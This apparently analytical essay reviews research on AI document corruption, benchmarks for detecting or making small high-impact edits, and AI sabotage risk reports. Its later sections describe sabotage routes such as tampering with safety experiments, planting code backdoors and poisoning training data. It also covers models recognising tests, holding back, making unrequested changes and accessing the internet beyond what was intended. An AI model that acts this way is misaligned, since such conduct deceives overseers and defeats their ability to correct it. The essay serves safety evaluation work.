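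Records can also be wrong when nobody meant to falsify them. The British Post Office used a computer system called Horizon for its branch accounts, and accused branch operators of fraud and false accounting when they showed shortfalls. According to a Post Office board paper, the High Court found a "material risk" that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls (*Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, 2019). The court also found that Fujitsu, the system's supplier, could edit branch data remotely, with "inadequate" controls. By then, courts had convicted many people based on these records. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that many went to jail and at least seven of the scandal's victims died by suicide.

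AI models now make accidental errors in documents too. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when people hand a model a long series of edits without checking the results. They asked a model to make a change and then, in a new session, to undo it. One task was to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. If the model does both steps correctly, it restores the original document, so the researchers don't need to write a correct answer for each task.

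The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all. They used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music. The model also received related files that it didn't need. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that scored how well the final document matched the original in content, not wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

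By the end, the 19 models had lost half their score on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, finished with 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100, an average loss of about 25 percent. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Giving models tools for editing files didn't help. GPT 5.4's final score was slightly lower with tools, at 68.3.

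Each field's score gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so a 25 percent loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial products can reduce the damage with extra checks. Models are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, finished with a score of only 14.7. Current models would probably beat all of these scores.

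About 80 percent of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 points, while many others did almost no harm. By the end, 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 50 percent of Claude 4.6 Opus's had included at least one of these large errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly left it in place but introduced errors into it. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a deletion, but finding a wrong amount means checking the amounts.

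Newer agents still make changes that nobody asked for. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three agents on spreadsheets, slides and text documents. OpenAI's Codex, running a GPT-6 model, made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but fully passed only 42. In the other eight, it also made a hidden worksheet visible. That could be harmless, or it could show a client figures that a company meant to keep private.

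In a harder task, another agent reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The spreadsheet looked correct, but the figure would no longer update when the data changed. None of the agents passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which required consistent changes across three files. However, a single failed check fails a task, and no independent reviewers have judged whether a user would have found the files acceptable.

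Agents can also damage good work under pressure. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* that some agents did so in up to 60 percent of runs after a false accusation that their work had caused a problem.

### Telling an accident from tampering

Frequent accidents hide deliberate edits in records just as they do in code. If tampering and accidents each affect one in 1,000 of a company's finished records, half of the altered records an auditor finds were tampered with. If careless use of AI raises the accident rate to 100 in 1,000, only about one in 100 altered records was tampered with, and the auditor might reasonably stop investigating altered records.

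A rate of 100 in 1,000 may be too high for ordinary office work, but it is well below the rate of large errors that Laban and colleagues found after 20 edits. Accidental errors may also be bigger than the deliberate edit, so an auditor who started with the most badly damaged documents could take a long time to reach one with a single wrong figure.

The Post Office case shows the danger of the opposite mistake. If people assume a computer's records are accurate, they may blame a person for the computer's error. An organisation that uses AI to edit its accounts should therefore be slow to treat a wrong figure as evidence of fraud.

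Saving a copy of the document after every edit would help with both problems, especially if a hash chain protected the copies. An auditor could then find the edit that changed a figure and check whether anyone had asked for it. If nobody had, the change was either an accident or tampering, and the copies alone wouldn't show which. The log would also need to record whether a person or an AI agent made each edit, because that information is easy to lose if the agent works through an employee's account.

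### Tests of AI models on logs

No public benchmark appears to test whether a model can find the log entry where a change would matter most, or notice that someone has changed an entry.

The closest benchmark is AuditBench, which *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses to test five leading models. It contains logs from Linux and Windows computers in more than 50 scenarios, some with an attack and some without. The models do four security-team tasks, such as sorting through alerts and finding how an intruder kept access to a machine. They use the logs as evidence of what happened, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they would notice a false log.

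*Towards Secure Logging* (2026) tests models on 101 real security flaws in the code that writes logs, not on altered entries. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, covers systems that search logs for unusual events or signs of a dishonest employee. Success at these searches is weak evidence that a model would notice tampering, because deleting the record of an unusual event makes a log look more normal.

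A short program can detect later changes to a log with a hash chain and a safely stored final code, so testing whether models notice them would be pointless. The skill matters more for records like the jail's forms, where a reader has to compare the entries with other evidence, such as video or door records, to find out whether they were ever true.

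## How a test of this skill could be built and scored

Designers can take most parts of a test of high-leverage editing from existing studies. They first have to choose the model's task. In existing tests, the model has to find a deliberately inserted flaw, choose between two versions of a text, or make a change. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at the other two.

### Finding, choosing and making

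*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could find errors in whole research papers. An AI model first inserted an error that undermined one of a paper's main claims. Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten passages in each that might contain an error, most serious first. Limits on the number and length of the passages kept a model from getting full marks by quoting the entire paper. GPT-5 did best, with the inserted error among its ten passages in 39.1 percent of cases and among its first three in 19.2 percent.

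*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the sounder of two versions of an experiment. It pairs descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers with copies that each contain one planted flaw in the method. A typical description is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2 percent of it. Because the model sees both versions and can easily find the edit by comparing them, the test mostly measures whether it understands the edit's effect. Claude Opus 5 picked the right version in both orders of presentation for 77.9 percent of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent.

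The researchers also had models rate each version separately, from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher rating. Every model scored lower than it had with the two versions side by side, by 4 to 19 percentage points when each order of the side-by-side comparison is counted separately. Opus 5 was again the best, with 68.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Getting a pair right in one format was only weakly correlated with getting it right in the other (0.17 to 0.26). Results on single pairs are noisy, which lowers these correlations, so the two tasks may be more closely related than they appear. Still, a model that chooses well between two versions of a contract could be much worse at judging a single contract on its own.

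Making a change is the hardest of the three to test, because testers need to know how good the best possible edit is. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a harmless way to do it in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. Each model then had to change the person's details to flip its own prediction. Each of the three tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of details, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change that would work.

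When the researchers asked for any change that worked, the models nearly always produced one, but it was usually far bigger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that worked, the models tended to change too little, and the average success rate on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all three tasks, the models found a smallest working change in only about 15 percent of cases.

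This test scores models on making a small, decisive change, but it leaves out most of the searching because a record has only two to four details, whereas a contract has thousands of words. The researchers also chose the effect in advance, so the models didn't have to decide which effect would matter most. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

Xi and colleagues' work also contains some indirect evidence about how well AI can make such edits, since AI models wrote the errors. Human reviewers judged 53 of 59 errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 by GPT-5 to be genuine scientific errors. But the researchers had already thrown out the errors that the model called too easy or could find again in a fresh session. Only 7 percent of GPT-5's original 9,154 errors survived this filtering, so the reviewers' judgments are weak evidence of how often a model gets such an edit right the first time.

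| Design | What the model sees | What it has to do | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | A whole altered paper | Point to the planted error | Deciding where an error would do most harm |
| Ebadian and colleagues, side by side | The original and the altered version | Choose the sounder one | Searching for the difference |
| Ebadian and colleagues, separately | One version | Rate its soundness | Pointing to the flaw |
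| Mayne and colleagues | A record of two to four details | Make the smallest change that flips a prediction | Long documents and a choice of effects |

The standard way to find out whether several tests measure one ability is to compare their scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should be less closely tied to scores on tests of other abilities. No published study appears to have checked this for finding, choosing and making small edits. Until one does, the safest course is to measure each component of the skill separately, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend for compound skills in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks.

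### What counts as the right answer

Planting a mistake in a text gives testers a known answer, but the text may also contain mistakes that nobody planted. A model usually gets no credit for reporting those, as with the legal puzzles built by Sadler and Sherburn. Xi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only papers that had passed peer review at a leading conference.

The number of unplanned mistakes in a document can depend on how strict the reader is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, reports that the share of notes with something worth reporting rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent under a stricter standard, which left almost no clean notes to use as controls. Each test note also had exactly one planted error, while real notes often have several. When the researchers moved from test notes to real ones, both detections and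 false alarms rose steeply.

The planted flaw may also not be a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs, and estimate from the results that 86 percent of the benchmark is valid. For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. Reviewers accepted 66 percent of the pairs that all three of the strongest models had failed, compared with 93 percent of those where at least two had succeeded, so some of the models' apparent failures are due to invalid pairs.

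This is a problem for testers who make a benchmark harder by removing the items current models can solve, as both of these projects did. Models will often fail a pair that has no right answer, so the filter tends to keep it. Human checking therefore matters most for the items left after filtering.

Testers can instead leave out questions on which experts might differ. One task in *MExAS* (2026) is to find the few faulty texts in a large collection of medical texts, some of them from MEDEC, the test of errors in clinical notes. For this task, *MExAS* uses only texts about a diagnosis, a cause or an organism. It leaves out nearly 3,700 others, mostly about treatment or the next step in care, because those questions are more open-ended. This makes the marking more reliable, but it removes the decisions that most directly affect the patient.

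Whoever builds the test also chooses its difficulty. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues describe a legal software company that advertised accuracy above 94 percent on a test of whether one court case overrules another. The test was so easy that programs that only count words get almost perfect scores on it. A score for finding seeded flaws means just as little without examples of the flaws or a simple program's score to compare it with.

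### Clean controls and both orders

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) show how well a model can score by flagging everything. They tested 15 open models on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, where only one note contains an error. The models saw one note at a time. A pair counts as correct only if the model flags the note with the error and does not flag the other.

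Tossing a coin for each note would get both notes right in 25 percent of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that. They could do worse than chance because models tend to give two nearly identical notes the same answer, whereas a coin gives them different answers half the time. The smallest Gemma 3 model flagged 94 percent of the faulty notes and 93 percent of the sound ones, and got both notes right in under 5 percent of pairs.

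The usual summary score, F1, would have hidden this. It combines recall and precision in one number between 0 and 1. If half the notes are faulty, a program that flags every note gets a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. On the exam-based texts from MEDEC, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest scores on pairs.

These models were small or fairly old. On the same texts, GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, got 42.3 percent of the pairs right, while the best open model got 24.3 percent. The method is useful for testing any model because each altered text is paired with a control that differs only in the edit. If the controls were unrelated clean documents, a model could score well by reacting to length or subject.

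When a model sees both versions at once, it may favour one position, as the models that compared medical guidelines did. Randomising the order keeps this preference from raising or lowering the average score, but measuring its strength requires showing every pair in both orders. In the tests by Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66 percent of the time when each order was scored separately, but right in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs.

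Lucky guesses don't seem to explain most of the difference between the stricter and looser scores. The researchers had another model read the explanations from pairs that a model got right in only one order. In 92 percent of these cases, Opus 4.6 had correctly identified the planted flaw. It evidently understood the flaw but changed its verdict when it read the versions in the other order. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model as a reviewer should therefore look at the stricter score. The looser one may be more relevant to a dangerous-capability evaluation, since a person who wants to misuse a model can ask twice.

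### What a flag is worth

In most tests, about half of the items are faulty. In real collections the share is usually far lower, which changes what a good score means. If 10 of 1,000 contracts are altered, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the altered ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 9 altered contracts and about 50 unaltered ones.

- The reviewer catches 9 of the 10 altered contracts.
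- Of the 990 sound contracts, the reviewer flags 5 percent, or about 50.
- About 59 contracts now have a flag, and 9 of them deserve it, which is roughly 15 percent.

On a test with 500 altered contracts and 500 sound ones, the same reviewer would catch 450 and wrongly flag 25, so about 95 percent of the flags would be right. *MExAS* came closer to ordinary conditions by making only 4 percent of its medical texts faulty. At that rate, about 43 percent of this reviewer's flags would be right.

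If the reviewer caught all 10 altered contracts with the same number of false alarms, the share of correct flags would rise only from 15 to 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent, while still missing one altered contract, would raise that share to almost half. When alterations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the last few points of recall, and testers need a large number of clean controls to measure that rate precisely.

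Many reviewers rate how suspicious a document is instead of answering yes or no, so somebody has to choose the rating at which a document is flagged. The AUROC score (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered document gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

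For example, suppose three altered documents get ratings of 90, 70 and 40, and two clean ones get 60 and 20. There are six ways to pair an altered document with a clean one, and the altered one has the higher rating in all but one of them (40 against 60). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A model that gives every document the same rating scores 0.5, so flagging everything does no better than random guessing. The study by Ebadian and colleagues also compares separate ratings, but it compares each altered text only with its own original. AUROC compares it with every clean text, which is harder if some subjects look more suspicious than others.

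AUROC does not depend on how rare alterations are. The contract reviewer who answers only yes or no has an AUROC of 0.925 whether 1 contract in 100 is altered or half of them are. Anyone deciding whether to use that reviewer would still need to work out what share of the flagged contracts are actually altered, which is 15 percent when 1 contract in 100 is altered.

An overall AUROC can also be high when a model does poorly on the cases that matter most. In a medical example from Guha and colleagues, a model that looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain. A drain is a sign that doctors have already found and treated the problem, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed the diagnosis. A test of high-leverage edits could have the same problem if it included many harmless edits and a few disastrous ones and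 reported only the average.

### Separate marks, and the trouble with a ratio

A model can detect an error without locating it, or point to the right sentence for the wrong reason. Several tests, including MEDEC, therefore give separate marks. In CLAUSE, the test of altered contracts, Roy Choudhury and colleagues first check whether the passage a model identifies shares a sentence with the planted flaw. A model judge then rates the explanation for accuracy, completeness, clarity and legal reasoning, and a further mark covers whether the tested model cited the right law.

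Zhang and Beheshti's results show why scoring location alone isn't enough. They looked at pairs in which a model had flagged both the faulty note and the sound one. On the MEDEC texts, the models had quoted the faulty sentence as evidence in about 70 percent of these pairs. In 38 percent, they had also quoted the matching sentence from the sound note as an error. In those cases, the models found the right place but didn't distinguish the correct statement from the wrong one. Some of their success at locating may not reflect skill, because the sentence with the diagnosis is an obvious one to quote.

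Most published tests don't score how serious a flaw's consequences are. Ebadian and colleagues require every planted flaw to damage the experiment, but they score a flaw that slightly weakens the result the same as one that makes it worthless. A test of small edits with large consequences would need to add an existing measure of consequence, such as money lost or a harm that a program can check for.

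Dividing the consequence by the size of the edit gives a poor score for ranking models. A one-word edit that costs $1,000 and a 100-word edit that costs $100,000 have the same ratio, though most people would much rather suffer the first. The ratio also doubles when an edit shrinks from two words to one, even if the damage stays the same, and counting characters instead of words could change the ranking. When somebody exploits an existing flaw without editing anything, the edit size is zero and the ratio is undefined.

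Mayne and colleagues scored whether a change flipped the model's prediction separately from how much larger the change was than necessary. When they asked OpenAI's o3 for any change that flipped its prediction, it succeeded every time, but its changes were larger than necessary by 16 to 50 percent of the range of the data, depending on the task. When they asked for the smallest such change, it succeeded only about 40 percent of the time, but the successful changes were too large by just 1 or 2 percent of the range. A combined score could rate these two performances about equally.

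The size figures cover only the changes that worked. Excess edit distance, which measures unnecessary changes in repaired code, has the same limit when researchers average it over successful repairs. A model that fails nine times in ten could still score very well on these measures, so the success rate has to appear next to them. Detectability also needs a separate figure.

### Human baselines and model judges

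A score of 40 percent could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how an expert would do. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4 percent include a comparison with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests that combine images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and just one stated a time limit. Leaving out the time limit is a serious omission for a test of finding flaws, because a lawyer with a day to read a contract should find many more flaws than one with ten minutes.

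Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, a report should give the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. If there is no baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. None of this is specific to chemistry or biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports from three developers with the standard. All three included some of the details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, consistent practices for testing AI are only beginning to emerge.

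The test needs a human baseline even if people have already checked its items. The reviewers for Ebadian and colleagues knew that one version in each pair had been altered and saw the differences highlighted, so their verdicts don't show how well people would do without help.

If the answers are long, testers usually need a model judge, which can be wrong too. Xi and colleagues compared their automatic marking with human annotators' judgments. The annotators disagreed with each other in 11 percent of 285 cases about whether a model had found the planted error. Where they agreed, 91 percent of the successes reported by the automatic marking were real, and it missed 2 percent of the real successes. Those results are good, but they leave out the cases that people found hard to judge.

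A judge does worst when the thing it looks for is rare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. A model judge flagged a number of attempts, but people read a sample of them and found that every one in the sample was a false alarm. A judge scoring a test that models pass 2 percent of the time has the same problem as the reviewer with ten altered contracts in a thousand. To rule out this problem, testers need to grade far more answers by hand than the 25 in the study of legal puzzles.

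### Familiar texts and small samples

If a model was trained on the original document, it may notice the edit from memory. To reduce this risk, Xi and colleagues used papers that first appeared online after January 2025. They acknowledge that this didn't eliminate the risk, since one model's stated training cutoff was March 2025 and developers may add newer material in later stages of training.

Memory can lower a score as well. Ebadian and colleagues describe a model that claimed to remember the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the altered version because it matched the misquotation. So contamination can raise or lower a score, which makes the score harder to interpret. For legal tests, Sadler and Sherburn suggest writing an entirely new bill that fits into existing law. That would remove the familiar text, but they expect it to take a lot of lawyers' time.

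Expert-made items are expensive, so samples are often small. If a model gets 40 of 50 independent items right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 69 to 91 percent, which is too wide to separate most leading models. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Items are often not independent either. One of the sets that Zhang and Beheshti used has 190 faulty notes in Japanese but only 105 sound ones, so a single odd control can spoil several pairs. Ebadian and colleagues handled a similar problem by calculating their intervals from resampled whole papers, not single pairs. Using results from 22 AI models, NIST has shown that a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

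Results on short texts may not carry over to long ones, and better statistics can't fix that. Ebadian and colleagues describe their scores as optimistic because real proposals are messier, may have several weaknesses that interact, and come with no original for comparison. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. This is a particular concern for high-leverage edits, because abridging a document, as with the legal puzzles, narrows down where the flaw could be.

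### Models that recognise a test, refuse or hold back

Souly, Kirk and colleagues measured test recognition in two main ways. They counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. When the models could reason before answering, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 percent. The researchers also asked models to tell tests from real use, for example by showing them two records of an AI agent's work in random order and asking which was more likely to be a test.

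On ordinary programming tasks, the best model correctly judged whether it was being tested only 62 percent of the time, which suggests the setting was quite realistic. But models could still recognise the tests that offered a chance of sabotage. A request to find the most damaging change to a contract would probably also seem suspicious, however realistic the setting. If models rarely mention that they are being tested, that is weak evidence that they haven't noticed, because they may notice without saying so.

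Refusals affect scores even on harmless tests. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8 percent of the pairs in *Tampered ML*. It scored 79.6 percent on the pairs it answered, or 73.5 percent if refusals count as errors. The lower figure fairly describes what a user would get, but it understates the model's ability. The higher figure may also be inaccurate as a measure of ability if the declined pairs were harder or easier than the rest.

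Testers can see when a model refuses, but a model that holds back on purpose gives a weak answer that looks like an honest failure. They can't distinguish the two with any of the scoring methods described here. They can rule out some innocent explanations for a low score, such as too little reasoning. In *Tampered ML*, every model with an adjustable reasoning level did better when that level was raised.

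### What to publish

Published projects differ in what they release. Xi and colleagues released their code and their altered papers. Ebadian and colleagues published part of their benchmark and share the rest with researchers on request, but kept back the system that produces the flawed versions. Their files include a canary string, which is unusual text that helps check whether a model has trained on them. Sadler and Sherburn printed the code for their test with the instructions to the model blanked out, so that publication wouldn't affect future results. Ben Abacha and colleagues put the exam-based part of MEDEC online, but access to the real hospital notes requires a signed data use agreement.

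The hospital notes raise questions of privacy, but the other reasons given for secrecy are mostly about keeping the test usable. Guha and colleagues explain that openness lets outsiders find mistakes and gives them grounds to trust the results, but once a test is public, developers may train on it, by accident or on purpose, and its owner has to build another. NIST has started a programme that avoids this by testing models on unreleased data, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If a test is secret, however, outsiders can't discover that, say, one item in seven has no right answer. Publishing a representative sample, with the results of a human check, would solve much of that problem.

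Depending on the task, misuse can be a separate reason for secrecy. A collection of altered research papers, each with its error marked, would be of little use to an attacker. But if a test asked models for the most damaging change to real contracts or medical guidelines, its best answers would be a list of attacks ranked by harm. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an auditor, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. Mayne and colleagues could publish their code without this worry, because the edits in their study changed only a model's guess about somebody's income, health or house.

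Besides keeping the answers from the public, testers have to store them where the model they are testing can't reach them, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

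## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations should measure this skill

Testers could already build at least part of a test of high-leverage editing. Whether they should is a separate question, because every new test takes time from other safety work, and a collection of damaging edits is itself somewhat dangerous. The case for a test depends on five claims:

1. Skill at high-leverage edits is distinct from general competence.
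2. People or AI systems could do severe harm with it.
3. Existing evaluations miss it.
4. Testers can measure it validly.
5. Measuring it does more good than harm.

Nobody appears to have published this case as a whole, but developers, evaluators and critics have argued about parts of it, mostly when discussing whether AI agents might sabotage the organisations that use them.

### Whether it is more than ordinary expertise

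A sceptic could argue that there is no separate skill to test, because a lawyer who knows which clause a deal depends on is just a good lawyer. Several of the known cases fit this view. McVoy thought that only someone who knew the kernel could have made the 2003 Linux edit. The lawyers who wrote the legal puzzles worked in their own fields and still needed three to ten hours for each one. If the skill is just expertise, benchmarks of law, medicine and programming already measure most of it.

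Some results suggest the opposite. In RedlineBench, models did much worse at deciding what to change in a clean contract than in one where the other side's edits already showed where the dispute was. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested could nearly always flip a prediction, but seldom found the smallest change that would do it. But both studies compare one editing task with another, and neither tested whether a model's general ability would have predicted its score.

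In a survey described in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said the model had enough "raw power" for the work but was weak at understanding the organisation's priorities when it had to make trade-offs. Finding the most damaging small change also requires knowing what an organisation relies on, so the model may have been worse at this than its technical skill would suggest. However, this evidence is only the impressions of 16 people, and Anthropic has since replaced the model several times.

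Testers could find out whether an editing test adds information by giving it and a test of general ability to, say, 20 models. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9, general ability would account for 81 percent of the variation in editing scores (0.9 squared), and the editing test would add little to a ranking of the models. If the correlation were 0.5, general ability would account for only 25 percent, though some of the remaining variation would be noise.

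There is still a case for a test even if this skill turns out to correlate highly with expertise. Hacking is largely programming expertise too, and developers test for it anyway. Under the CSIS definition, a skill is dangerous if it removes an obstacle for somebody who wants to do harm, and many people who want to make a harmful edit lack the expertise. A human expert is expensive, can refuse, and might call the police, whereas a model with the same knowledge could read a thousand contracts overnight for whoever was paying. On this view, the skill has to be dangerous but needn't be distinct from expertise. That is a weaker claim than saying it is both, and it also supports a simpler response, which is to add a few questions about leverage to the expert-level tests that developers already run.

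### How small edits could become a catastrophe

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. None of the known cases comes near that. The General Motors filing affected part of a $1.5 billion claim, and the extra zero on an insulin dose killed one patient. The Post Office scandal ruined many lives but did not endanger the country. A critic could fairly argue that a framework for catastrophes should leave fraud and error to the courts, insurers and auditors that exist to deal with them.

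Nobody seems to have made this objection about small edits, but Anthropic has apparently reasoned similarly about hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats there. He thinks Anthropic left them out because they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but that in practice it needs to deal with them anyway.

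In at least three situations, small edits could do much more harm than they have so far. One is when many people rely on the same text, such as a national medical guideline or the code for XZ Utils.

An AI agent with access to a shared records system could also alter thousands of records at once, whereas a dishonest clerk alters them one at a time. People might then stop trusting even the accurate records. This is speculative, and no source makes the argument in this form. Making many edits is also risky for the attacker, because reviewers would have many chances to catch one and, once they did, would look for the rest.

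The remaining route is through AI research. In its February report, Anthropic treats sabotage as something that makes other catastrophes more likely, and prioritizes forms that could raise their probability by half or more. Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 2 percent, and sabotage that injures nobody directly raises it to 3 percent. The added percentage point makes the expected harm from the sabotage half the catastrophe's original expected harm.

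A high-leverage edit suits this route well. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model tampers with a few safety experiments to reverse their results, much as a few changed outcomes can reverse the conclusion of a clinical trial. A company might then release a dangerous model because it believed the experiments. Anthropic says its researchers try not to depend heavily on any one experiment, and that they investigate a finding in more ways the more they rely on it. This should make a single edit much less effective, if the researchers still do it when they are in a hurry.

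Small edits can cause severe harm in all of these fields, but they could plausibly cause catastrophic harm mainly in shared software and AI research, which makes those two fields a natural place for an AI developer to start. Hospitals, courts and legislatures have good reason to care about the other fields, but the harms they worry about are smaller than those that developers' frameworks were written to address.

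### What frameworks and risk reports cover

Developers' frameworks list the dangers each company has promised to test for. Anthropic's has four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, automated research, and sabotage by AI models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's framework, as of September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.

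The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks of a similar scale.

None of these documents has a category for altering records, contracts or laws. The cyber categories would cover using a model to plant a serious flaw in software, and the loss of control or misalignment categories would cover an agent that tampers with files on its own initiative. Asking a model which line of a medical guideline to change would probably fall outside all of them, unless a company added that risk itself.

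Anthropic's risk reports come closer. The one for February describes eight routes by which a model's sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and for most of them it gives a rough estimate of how many harmful actions the model would need to take and how hard these would be. METR reviewed the version of this analysis dated 11 February in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, and gave a verdict on each route. Four of the eight involve altering something that people or other models rely on:

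| Route | Harmful actions needed | Difficulty | Does METR agree that the risk is small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few | High | Yes |
| Backdoors in code, for later models to use | Few | High | Yes |
| Poisoned training data for later models | A moderate number | Moderate | Mostly |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Many | Moderate | Mostly |

The backdoors in this scenario are flaws that later AI models would find easily, that people would hardly notice, and that would make Anthropic's systems far easier to break into. Real code already has flaws, so a planted one would matter only if it helped attackers much more than the existing ones do. Anthropic thinks planting such a flaw would take either careful strategy or many attempts. To guard against this, it relies on the model's apparent lack of any goal of doing so, on monitoring of code changes, and on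 ordinary security tools such as limits on network traffic.

Decision sabotage means shaping the information that reaches officials so that a government acts in the model's interests. Anthropic expects this would take many interactions with officials and their advisers, so "high-leverage edit" describes it poorly, even though one altered figure in a briefing could in principle change a decision. METR had significant objections to the reasoning about decision sabotage but judged the reasoning about targeted sabotage and code backdoors sufficient.

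Anthropic comes very close to naming the skill when it discusses targeted sabotage. One of the two hurdles it sees for the model is "identifying sufficiently high-impact opportunities where bad behavior is unlikely to be caught". Yet neither of the two sabotage capability tests it describes measures how well a model does this. One assigns the harmful task, so the model doesn't choose it. Anthropic had no confidence in the results of the other because it had failed to draw out the model's ability.

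METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its two main objections were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough how the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, and that it had little evidence of what the model could not do. The evidence on autonomous work came mainly from the staff survey, which METR didn't trust to catch an emerging ability. METR was also more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against dramatic failures, but weaker evidence against small edits, which people may take years to find.

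METR had reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The pilot report listed nine routes, one of which, leaks that sabotage the developer, no longer has its own entry.

The August 2026 report keeps the same eight routes, with slightly different names. According to Mowshowitz, much of its argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

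Mowshowitz agrees that the risk from current models is low but thinks several of the arguments for this are weak. He doubts that ruling out eight routes rules out all others, since Anthropic drew up the list and its defences together. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice sabotage. In one of its own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites on three occasions. The company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

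He also objects that the August report leaves out honest mistakes. The February report had included them, at least where the stakes were high. A test of skill would not cover such mistakes, because an agent needs no skill to drop a decisive line by accident.

METR's newest review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covers the August report's section on automated research, not the one on sabotage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low as of mid-July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

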